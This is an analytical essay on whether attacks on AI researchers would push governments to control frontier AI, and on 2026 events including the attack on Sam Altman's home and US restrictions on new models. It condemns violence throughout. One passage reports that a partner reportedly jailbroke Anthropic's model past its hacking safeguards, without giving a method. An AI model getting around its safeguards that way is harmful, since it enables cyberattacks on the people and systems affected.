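# How states would respond to attacks on AI researchers, and what security control does to research speed and staffing

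## The claim that attacks would bring state control

Companies, rather than governments, currently do most of the work of building frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hire their own researchers, set their own research plans and mostly decide for themselves what to keep secret. Some people who write about the dangers of AI argue that violence against these researchers would end this arrangement. They expect that governments would put the work under police, security or military protection, and that it would then continue faster, in secret and with fewer cautious people doing it. If they are right, attacks motivated by fear of AI would increase the dangers the attackers feared.

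The question became pressing on 10 April 2026, when someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attack injured no one, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

Attacking people over the work they do is wrong and a serious crime, whatever governments would do afterwards. *Terrorism is bad actually*, a blog post in defence of AI safety advocates, bases the moral case on the idea that a civilisation settles its conflicts with words. Campaigners against frontier AI also reject violence. After the April attack PauseAI, a group that wants development halted, called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for", as quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. How governments would respond is a separate, factual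 question, and people on both sides of the AI debate tend to answer it more confidently than their evidence supports.

### Five levels of state involvement

"State control" can mean a police investigation or an army takeover, and an argument that starts with the first can slide into the second without anyone noticing. A five-step scale keeps them apart:

1. **Policing and prosecution.** Prosecutors brought charges after the April attack.
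2. **Guards for people and sites.** Iran gave bodyguards to some of its nuclear scientists after a series of killings that began in 2010.
3. **Secrecy and staff vetting imposed on private employers.** US defence contractors may put only vetted staff on secret work.
4. **Government direction of work that stays in companies.** In 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars and gave the car makers war work instead.
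5. **State or military custody of the programme.** The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Nationalization, the transfer of a company or programme to state ownership, is one form of level 5. A state need not go through the levels in order, and it can stop at any of them. At levels 1 and 2, research continues much as before. From level 3 upwards, the state has a say in who does the work and what they may tell each other, so attacks would have to lead to at least level 3 to bring "control" in any meaningful sense.

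Level 3 relies on security clearances and compartmentalization. A security clearance is official permission to see secret information, which a government gives after investigating the applicant's background. A programme loses time because new employees cannot do the secret part of their jobs until they are cleared, and it loses people because some applicants never are. Compartmentalization limits each worker to the secret information that his or her own task requires. Under strict rules, an engineer who prepares training data for a model might hold a clearance and still not learn how colleagues train it. Because these limits restrict what colleagues can discuss, two teams may each solve the same problem, or a mistake may survive because nobody who could recognise it is allowed to see the work.

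### The argument that violence would backfire

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* makes the fullest version of the claim. It was posted before the April attack on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Its argument begins with securitization, which means treating a matter as a security threat, so that security agencies decide it under exceptional rules. The author expects that after an act of violence, officials would stop seeing AI safety as a policy debate. Decisions would move from open forums to classified settings dominated by defence agencies, and the public would lose its oversight when it most needed it.

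The next step in the argument is that leaders facing credible threats to their lives would think in the shorter term and speed up rather than pause, hoping to reach safety through technological superiority. This is hard to reconcile with the first step, because a chief executive's state of mind would matter less if defence agencies had taken over the decisions. Perhaps both happen in turn, with executives rushing before officials arrive, but the author gives no order of events.

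The argument then claims that laboratories would cite security as a reason to classify research, cancel outside audits and remove protections for whistleblowers, and that an internal critic could face criminal liability as well as a ruined career. A frightened company can restrict access and dismiss its auditors without the state's help, but only a government can classify research in the legal sense or repeal a whistleblower law. So part of this step is a corporate reaction that might follow any bad scare, and part is a level 3 intervention, which requires a government decision.

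Last, attacks would change who works in the field. Association with violence would put off the researchers who care most about careful development. Companies would keep anyone sympathetic to safety concerns away from their leaders, and people comfortable with secrecy and quick decisions would rise during a crisis. Those who remained would unite, since they would treat a harmed colleague as a symbol of loyalty and see outside critics as enemies.

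This is a persuasive list of things that could go wrong, but it is thin as a forecast because nearly every step is hedged with "would likely" and the author offers no episode in which any of them took place. Decent people also want the conclusion to be true, which makes errors easy to miss. One commenter complained that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to turn up and correct the post. The author agreed, and mentioned having asked two AI systems to look for mistakes. Another commenter doubted the step about stigma, arguing that a violent faction would probably set itself apart from the mainstream, as radical environmentalists have done, and that those groups have had little effect on ordinary climate activism.

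### Whether anyone is indispensable

A second argument against violence does not depend on any reaction from the state. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for some twenty years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, published it three days after the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argues that no single researcher holds the missing secret. Researchers are all looking for pieces of a puzzle, and if an accident removed the person about to find the next piece, somebody else would find a different one a few months later. Executives are no harder to replace. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close it down, he would lose his job to someone who would keep it open. The ruin of a whole company would not change much either, because the scarce input is specialised chips. Nvidia, which makes them, can sell all it produces, so other companies would buy the chips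 that the ruined company no longer bought.

Yudkowsky also argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not provide 5% more time. Some steps in research have to wait for others, so its speed is not proportional to the number of people working in parallel. He concludes that only a ban that holds everywhere could work, and that only states can make one. He also distinguishes lawful force by states from unlawful force by individuals. In a well-functioning state, lawful force comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn and follow to avoid it, but they cannot avoid an individual's violence this way.

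The argument about replacement is strong for a field with thousands of researchers and several competing companies, but it covers only the loss of a person or, at most, a company. A clearance rule that applied to every laboratory at once would be different, because staff could not escape it by changing employer. The argument also applies poorly to past state weapons programmes that had a single employer and no domestic rival. Such a programme had no second company ready to pick up the work, so losses that hurt it might barely affect AI research.

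Yudkowsky and the LessWrong author also need to prove different things. Yudkowsky's main claim is that violence fails, and he adds that it harms the cause. The LessWrong author needs to show that it backfires, which is much harder. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, a reader who had reviewed the research on protest movements was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent ones make things worse. These figures are about the effects of protest and don't directly measure whether a government would take over an industry.

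The obvious objection to Yudkowsky is that attacks would frighten researchers. Replacing colleagues who quit because they no longer think the job is worth the danger is harder than replacing one who was lost, because the same fear discourages their replacements. On this view, it is reasonable to think that violence could slow AI development, and analogies that make the idea sound absurd will not persuade anyone who holds it.

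Even if the objection is sound, violence can still be hopeless. Frightening an industry this large into stopping would take more secret coordination than anyone could plausibly achieve, and any pause might last only until better-protected people resumed the work. An international ban looks difficult, but its supporters can organise in public and move towards it through smaller laws. Someone who thinks fear would work in principle therefore has a practical reason to reject violence, as well as the moral one.

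The LessWrong post says fear would make leaders go faster, while the objection says it would make researchers stop. These are guesses about different people, and both could be right. A chief executive with a company to protect may respond to a threat by pressing on, while an engineer with other job offers may take one. Guards, the level 2 response, would counter the second effect by making the engineer feel safer, without giving the state any say over the research.

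### Three predictions, and why pace could go either way

The claim that attacks would bring state control is really three predictions, and each can fail without the others.

The first is that the state takes control, which here means reaching level 3 or above because of the attacks. It is hard to show that the attacks were the cause, because governments take over research for many reasons, above all war and foreign rivalry, and proposals for a government AI project already exist for reasons unrelated to domestic safety. If a state that was going to take control anyway does so a month after an attack, the attack may have been only the occasion for it.

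The second prediction concerns pace, meaning how fast a programme reaches its technical goals. Pace is easy to confuse with spending or headcount, but both can rise while results come more slowly. The third concerns attrition, which covers everyone a programme loses through resignation, refusal, exclusion or death. These losses need separate counts, because a scientist who quits out of fear leaves for a very different reason from one whom officials exclude as a security risk after a background check. The rival possibility is that staff unite and hardly anyone leaves.

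Any combination of state control, staff losses and research speed is possible. A government might stop at level 1 while a company's staff gradually leave. Or it might seize a programme, lose a tenth of the scientists and still finish sooner. A historical case is therefore useful only if it shows what prompted the state to act, how much control it took, who left or refused to work, how research speed changed, and what else could explain the result.

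The claim is least settled on the pace of research, because securitization can both speed it up and slow it down. A government that decides a technology is vital to its security can pay for almost anything. It can also give the programme priority for scarce goods, which may matter more than money for AI. If Nvidia already sells every chip it makes, as Yudkowsky says, extra state funding would at first mostly raise prices, whereas an order giving one programme first claim on the supply would change who can train the largest models. That programme would speed up while others waited for chips, so the pace of the field as a whole might rise, fall or stay the same.

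Secrecy, on the other hand, slows research. Recruits wait for clearances, and some candidates are excluded because of their nationality or associations. Researchers cannot publish or compare notes, and cannot easily consult an outsider who has seen the problem before. Yudkowsky's point about time also applies here. If some research steps have to follow one another, doubling the staff does not halve the time needed, but a delay in approving the one person needed for the next step delays every step after it. Vetting and reorganisation cause the most disruption at the start, while money takes time to turn into buildings and machines, so a takeover might slow the work for a year and speed it up after that.

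The LessWrong post includes both possibilities without reconciling them. In one passage, frightened leaders accelerate. In another, attacks on individuals move talent and capital to safer places "without altering the fundamental trajectory", which is close to predicting no change in pace.

### Foreign states and domestic extremists

Who carries out an attack may affect the response as much as the attack itself. When a foreign government kills a scientist, the victim's government faces a hostile state and will naturally turn to its intelligence services and armed forces. A citizen who attacks out of conviction is a criminal suspect, whom police can arrest and a court can try. Officials described the April attack as domestic terrorism, according to KPRC's *Houston-area man facing federal charges for attack targeting OpenAI founder Sam Altman* (2026). Police, the FBI and prosecutors applied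 that label, so their work belongs at level 1, even though the label sounds like securitization.

The measures also differ in purpose. Clearances and compartmentalization exist mainly to stop secrets from leaking to spies, and they do very little against a stranger who is angry at a famous executive. A domestic attack would therefore need a further step to lead to level 3, most likely suspicion of insiders. If officials or employers came to believe that some staff sympathised with the attackers, vetting everyone would start to look like protection. The LessWrong author makes a similar prediction, that companies would come to view employees who raise concerns as possible security threats.

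Even a serious foreign threat to an industry that governments call strategic does not automatically lead to state intervention. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation reporting that spies from countries including China, Russia and Persian Gulf states are targeting American AI companies more often and more aggressively. Yet the Trump administration reduced one part of the government's response by disbanding a strike force that the Justice and Commerce departments had set up to fight technology theft. The companies have been strengthening their own security, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from the intelligence world. A killing by a foreign power would surely provoke a stronger response than theft does.

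A government responding to domestic extremism could instead direct exceptional measures at AI's critics and leave the laboratories alone. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* describes a real trend of political violence by people opposed to the technology industry or to industrial society, and suggests that apocalyptic talk about AI, much of it from the industry's own leaders, may be making it worse. A government that accepted this diagnosis would have reason to watch campaigners more closely, but no particular reason to vet engineers. The LessWrong author also expects measures against critics, including surveillance, asset seizures, and banks and web hosts refusing to serve safety organisations. This would be securitization in the full sense, but the companies could continue to run frontier AI as they do now.

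## Attacks on AI companies in 2026 and the official response

The attacks and threats of 2026 are the most direct test so far of whether violence against AI companies leads to state control, but the test is a mild one, since the April attack injured nobody and police had a suspect in custody the same day. A government that answers such an attack with ordinary police work might still react very differently to one or more killings, so a calm response in 2026 is only weak evidence against the prediction that violence brings state control. A severe response would have strongly supported that prediction by showing how little provocation a government needs.

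### The attacks and threats

AI companies were already receiving threats before April. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI employees in San Francisco had to shelter in place in November 2025 after a man threatened to attack staff at the company's offices.

On 10 April 2026, according to prosecutors, a man from Texas started a fire at Altman's home and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. When police arrested him there, he was carrying a document that opposed AI and called for crimes against the industry's chief executives and investors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The document is the main public evidence that the attack had a political purpose.

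A few days later, a passenger in a car appeared to fire a gun towards Altman's home, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026). The timing raised fears of copycats but doesn't establish a motive. A shooting in Indianapolis the same month is clearer evidence of hostility to AI, or at least to data centres. A city councilman who had supported a data centre developer's rezoning request said someone had shot at his home and left a note reading "no data centers".

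On 15 April, a man entered Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence, according to the opening of a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency. His words could have been a threat or the warning he claimed to be giving. By July, the Journal had concluded that violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to real incidents, according to the summary of *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), as republished by the Hindustan Times. Some of the rise may come from better record-keeping, because a company that looks harder for threats will find more of them even if the true number stays the same.

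### The prosecution and the defence's account

Federal prosecutors and San Francisco's district attorney both charged the Texas man. The federal charges, filed on 13 April, are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries between five and 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The eight state charges are heavier. They include two counts of attempted murder, the second concerning a security guard, according to ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026), and neither alleged victim was a researcher.

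News reports called the attack "domestic terrorism", a label that Craig Missakian, the US Attorney for northern California, used only conditionally. He said that if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or to coerce officials, "we will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". Neither of the two federal charges is a terrorism charge. US law defines domestic terrorism but has no general crime of that name, so the label mostly affects how investigators rank a case and how long a sentence prosecutors seek. An FBI official used slightly stronger language, promising to protect "our nation's innovation leaders" and the companies that drive the economy, but still promised only law enforcement, which is level 1.

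The defence disputes that the attack was political. At the first court appearance, on 14 April, the public defender Diamond Ward told reporters that the man had been having "an acute mental health crisis" and that the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In May, Newsday (2026) reported, Ward said the defendant had publicly argued for peaceful ways of dealing with the danger of AI. She also suggested that prosecutors were trying to win Altman's favour, and she got the judge to order a mental health evaluation.

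The suspect pleaded not guilty on 5 May. At a bail hearing a week later, his lawyers said that he had no criminal record, had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, and had been seeing a psychiatrist since February. The prosecutor replied that the suspect had spent weeks preparing the attack, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that the suspect might be seriously ill but considered him a danger to the public and refused to release him, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

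The court heard on 8 July that the defendant has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution. His lawyers were not seeking diversion at that stage. Ward said that the defendant had acute psychosis in April and was now receiving treatment. The judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

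Prosecutors and defence may both be partly right, since people with psychosis can hold political beliefs and weeks of preparation do not rule out illness. But Missakian's condition for treating the attack as terrorism depends on what the man was trying to achieve. If a court accepted that illness explained the attack, rather than a plan to change policy, the case for terrorism would weaken, and it would be harder to present him as the product of a movement.

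### The "anti-tech extremism" reports

Security agencies have meanwhile been writing about a much larger group of people than the one man being prosecuted. Wired obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, the regional offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Many of the reports connect hostility to AI with possible domestic terrorism, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. They use the term "anti-tech violent extremism", which Wired could not find in the department's or the FBI's public reports on domestic extremism, so the category seems to be new.

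New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that disruption from AI over the next five years might fuel large protests that turn into unrest and extremist violence. It also highlighted the trial of the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI and alleged links to several murders. A bulletin from Virginia warned that anti-government extremists might scout technology facilities, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. Several fusion centres were also following town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centres planned for their neighbourhoods.

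Civil-liberties advocates object that a category this broad treats environmental campaigning and ordinary criticism of powerful companies as a counterterrorism matter. Some of the behaviour the reports treat as suspicious, such as taking photographs or attending demonstrations, is a normal part of lawful protest. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, said that intelligence reports have a history of treating protest, or merely strong opinions, as a precursor to violence. He called reports of suspicious activity "incredibly unreliable", because loose standards let officers see what they want to see.

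The FBI replied that it investigates individuals who commit or intend to commit violence, and criminal activity that breaks federal law or threatens national security. It declined to comment further. Homeland Security and the New York bureau did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions. The FBI's answer reasonably describes when it opens a case, but it does not address the advocates' complaint, which is about intelligence files. A resident who speaks at a budget meeting may end up in one without ever being investigated.

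These reports come closer to securitization than anything else officials did in 2026 in the name of preventing anti-AI violence, but they target the industry's opponents and leave the laboratories alone. The LessWrong post against violence predicted this part of the reaction when it warned of surveillance of critics. A file on a campaigner, however intrusive, gives the government no say over who trains a model, so it remains policing on the five-level scale.

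The April attack also probably did not cause the shift. Protests against data centres had been spreading, and hundreds of local groups opposed new sites. President Trump had separately told federal agencies to look harder at movements that his administration considers hostile to American institutions or capitalism. His earlier National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 called for a national strategy against political violence with a focus on "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". Agencies with those instructions might have written about angry opponents of AI even without the attack on Altman's house. The attack may have done little more than give them an example to cite.

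By September the administration had a second reason for suspicion, which was China. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) describes a Justice Department notice warning that anyone who furthers the goals of a foreign power through public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Two days earlier Trump had begun a series of posts blaming opposition to AI and data centres on a conspiracy that pleased only China. In one he called people who say AI will destroy the world "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Republicans in Congress had been asking for action since June, when Senate Intelligence Committee chair Tom Cotton requested an investigation into foreign efforts to turn Americans against data centres.

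Klippenstein, who is openly hostile to the policy, concludes that the notice is aimed at AI's critics. The notice names no particular protests, and he infers the target from its timing and the president's posts, which is plausible but unproven. Even if he is right, the episode supports the backfire argument less than it first appears to, because officials justified pressure on critics by citing foreign propaganda, which they could have done in a year without any violence.

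### Guards and critical infrastructure

The guards at the AI companies' San Francisco offices are below level 2, because they work for private security firms that the AI companies pay. A company can spend heavily on such protection and still keep full authority over its research.

The US government could become more involved through its list of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose loss would badly damage security, the economy or public health. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, coordinates the 16 sectors on the list, largely through partnerships in which officials and companies talk in confidence and share information about risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*.

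In 2026, two groups outside government proposed adding AI to the list. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), published in June by the American Security Project, a think tank, recommends making AI data centres the 17th sector, with federal minimum standards for cybersecurity and physical security and more money and staff for CISA. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked for a designation covering the whole AI sector. ARI (2026) argues that the weaknesses it worries about cross company boundaries, so no single company can defend against them.

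Neither group bases its proposal on violence against researchers. ARI is concerned with attacks that take services offline or secretly insert malicious code into them. The American Security Project lists physical attacks on data centres alongside unstable power grids and a shortage of spare computing capacity. If the government adopted either proposal, it would be a mistake to attribute the decision to the events of April.

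The government may not need a 17th sector, because a Homeland Security programme called ANCHOR-CI, which began in July, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that he expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators to be added eventually. The programme also lets CISA quickly convene meetings about new cyber threats, but these are a different problem from an attack on someone's home.

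How far designation would move the companies up the scale depends on the measures that came with it. Sharing information would leave a company in charge of its own work. A physical security standard that covered only buildings would be a level 2 measure, but it would reach level 3 if it also required the government to vet the people who worked in them. Supporters could present that requirement as a small technical addition. The proposals at least show how site security might lead to staff vetting without an announced takeover.

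### Companies that watch their critics

AI companies do some of the surveillance themselves. In September 2026 the Prospect published an investigation by Daniel Boguslaw, who used job advertisements and interviews with Anthropic's security managers to argue that the company was building an extensive system for monitoring activists. One advertisement, for an intelligence specialist on a salary of at least $180,000, listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, along with terrorism, crime and foreign states. A security manager had said the goal was to move from reacting to incidents towards predicting and preventing them.

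Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment. In July, it had told the Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and said this let it notice escalation early. According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police.

If the people who later caused trouble were often already on the list, that supports the practice. But the Journal's finding does not include how many others on the list never did anything, and without that number nobody can tell whether the process was careful or very broad. A case from August shows the difficulty. Anthropic reported a man to San Francisco police for telling Claude, its AI model, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told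 the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Anthropic declined to show police the messages, citing its own policy, so officers could not check the accusation against what he had written.

Boguslaw's argument is weaker where he treats a job title or a listed duty as proof of what the company does to peaceful critics. The word "activism" in an advertisement could mean knowing that a protest will take place outside an office, or it could mean compiling a file on the person who organised it. His evidence also shows that the monitoring began before the April attack, since the interview in which the managers discussed keeping track of protests dates from 2025. The advertisement appeared after the attack, which may have sped up the existing programme.

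Boguslaw sees a danger in combining this work with a critical infrastructure designation. He argues that the companies would gain more access to federal intelligence and could influence which opponents the agencies regard as threats. Officials might then call opponents of data centres extremists because a company had done so first. This is speculation, since the designation has not happened, but each part of it has some basis. Anthropic already makes routine reports to police departments, and fusion centres already follow public meetings about data centres. If companies gained that kind of influence, it would complicate the idea that securitization moves power from laboratories to officials.

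### Effects on staff

Executives and ordinary researchers face different risks. Altman was the alleged target in April, the man in Anthropic's lobby spoke of an executive, and the August report to police concerned Amodei. Fortune suggests that Altman may be targeted because he is the industry's most visible figure. Most researchers are not famous, but they share a building with people who are, and the November 2025 threat was against OpenAI's staff in general.

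The companies have begun to treat attacks as a danger to all their employees. In the Anthropic job advertisement that Boguslaw found, the purpose of the role is to keep the company's employees, not only its leaders, ahead of changing threats. Such measures might reassure staff, but they might also frighten engineers who had not thought about the danger before.

The clearest disruption to ordinary work in 2026 followed a labour dispute. In August Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days because the contract guards at its offices might strike, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. Accounts differ on how close the guards were to striking. TechRadar reported that their union had not called a vote to authorise a strike, while Boguslaw wrote that the guards had announced an authorisation. Nobody had attacked the company that week, but it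 evidently believed that it needed guards when its researchers were in the office.

The short closure probably disrupted research very little. Anthropic requires staff to be in the office only about a quarter of the time, so most were used to working elsewhere. Such a company can keep working through a closure far more easily than a laboratory whose staff must be near a reactor or a test stand, and the same flexibility would help it through a longer period of threats.

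None of this measures attrition. A shelter-in-place order shows that employees were in danger, or that their employer thought so, but not whether any of them later resigned. The LessWrong prediction that cautious researchers would leave and the opposing prediction that fear would slow the whole field both have to be tested against figures on resignations and refused job offers. Those figures would have to count researchers and executives separately.

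Even good figures on resignations would be hard to interpret. TechRadar, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2026 and hoped for a valuation of around $2 trillion. Employees who hold shares and expect to be able to sell them soon have a very strong reason to stay, even if they are frightened. A low resignation rate before the listing would therefore not show that the threats had no effect, and many departures after it might be due more to money than to fear.

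## Government control of frontier AI and what prompted it

The US government took far more control of frontier AI in 2026 than its police work suggests, but it acted through other agencies and for reasons other than violence. Between February and July, officials threatened to commandeer one company's model, set up a scheme for inspecting new models before release, forced two models off the market and delayed a third. If violence had prompted these actions, there would probably be evidence of it in the reasons officials gave, the order of events, or which company they restrained.

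### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The government's first move came more than six weeks before the attack on Altman's home. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to let the military use its technology on the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, officials might declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

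Anthropic would not drop its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those bans in its original contract, but in January Hegseth directed that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since a supplier too risky to use can hardly be so essential that the government must force it to supply. An order under the Act would have been a level 4 intervention. A dispute over who sets the rules for military AI had led some officials to want that power over an AI company before anyone attacked Altman.

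### The June executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the government's later measures to that announcement. The attack on Altman's home happened in the same month, so the content of the measures is better evidence than timing alone of which event moved the government.

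On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which deals mostly with defending computer systems. It requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence.

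Trump's stated reasons for the order are cyber defence, national security and the theft of American technology by foreign adversaries. Nothing in the order concerns the physical safety of researchers. Its section on criminals, which could easily have mentioned violence against AI developers, is about people who use AI to break into computers.

The order was also milder than it might have been. Trump had called off the release of another version in May, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the one he signed as "narrowed", with no power to make companies share information about their latest models. This suggests the April attack did not create a demand for control, since compulsory powers could have been added in the weeks after it, when a draft was already before the president.

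### Two models withdrawn and a third delayed

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with hacking. It said a demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave a much graver account, which Rozenshtein presents alongside Anthropic's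 in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had broken the safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was and who had behaved unreasonably, but both were arguing about how people could misuse the model. Neither mentioned a threat to anyone who worked on it. The main rival explanation for the order is Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from his department.

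Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the department relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The directive was the closest the US came to level 3 in 2026, because the government was deciding by nationality which employees could use their own company's best models. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and that a lasting one would make it very hard for American companies to recruit abroad. The directive lasted less than three weeks, which was too short to test the prediction about recruitment.

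Before that dispute had ended, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, while the administration worked out how to test new models. They cited security concerns, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which calls it the first such request before an American model's launch. The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies. The government had approved them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), but OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had shared their participation with the government. The difference matters because the power to approve companies is also the power to exclude them.

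OpenAI said it had agreed to this process because it seemed the best route to a broad release within weeks, but that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared the release on 8 July. The process therefore delayed the launch by roughly two weeks, which hurt customers and revenue but did not necessarily slow research, since OpenAI's own staff could keep using and improving the model.

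OpenAI's chief executive had been attacked eleven weeks earlier, but a government worried about his safety would have had little reason to begin by restricting his company's customers. The government imposed the harsher measure on Anthropic, which in June stood out mainly for its fight with the Pentagon.

### A licence in all but name

Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step creates one. Once the Commerce Department had shown what it could do to Anthropic, other companies could not treat a White House request as optional. Critics with different politics reached the same view. When Trump signed the June order, a commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted that the "voluntary" scheme would work as compulsory pre-approval. By the end of the month, the commentator considered the prediction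 confirmed.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about the framework. This secrecy makes the system hard to place on the five-level scale. From what is publicly known, it looks like level 4 applied only at release, with officials influencing when a finished model goes out and who gets it first, and the company deciding what to research and whom to hire.

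An article on Just Security, a national security law site, argued in June that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system that lacked a basis in statute. That is probably right, but courts would have more trouble stopping an informal system, because when a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a judge to strike down.

Instead of tightening government control further, Trump signed an accord with six AI companies on 29 September that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". By then, the threats against AI companies described earlier had been rising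 for months.

### China's limits on travel

China's government began restricting individual AI workers earlier, also without any known attack on them. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and describe their meetings when they returned. Later, in March, The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled American competitors in January, had to hand over their passports.

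The Journal's sources gave two reasons. Officials feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese companies had got, and that the United States might have an executive detained to gain leverage in negotiations. The second fear had a precedent, because Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the telecommunications company Huawei, at Washington's request in 2018. This second reason is the closest either country's AI policy comes to controlling people in order to protect them, though the danger was arrest by a rival state rather than an attack.

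Travel bans served a third purpose in 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore, from leaving China while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta. The ban gave officials leverage over the sale and kept valuable people in the country.

China's controls on employees' movements count as level 3, even though the companies remained private. How easily a government can impose such controls depends heavily on its political system. Beijing could do so through quiet instructions, whereas Washington's one attempt to sort AI staff by nationality became a public dispute within hours. An attack that changed nothing in one country could therefore lead to severe restrictions in the other, because its government can impose them more easily.

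### What would trigger a national project

The measures so far fall well short of a state AI programme. Several writers have predicted or proposed one, and their reasons show what they think would prompt governments to start such a programme.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of government control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to have some form of project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted with the technology or could protect it from Chinese spies. He thought visible progress would prompt Washington to act, and compared it to governments in early 2020, which ignored the coronavirus until its growth became undeniable and then acted very quickly. He did not think formal nationalization was necessary, and imagined that companies might join under arrangements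 like the Pentagon's with its contractors.

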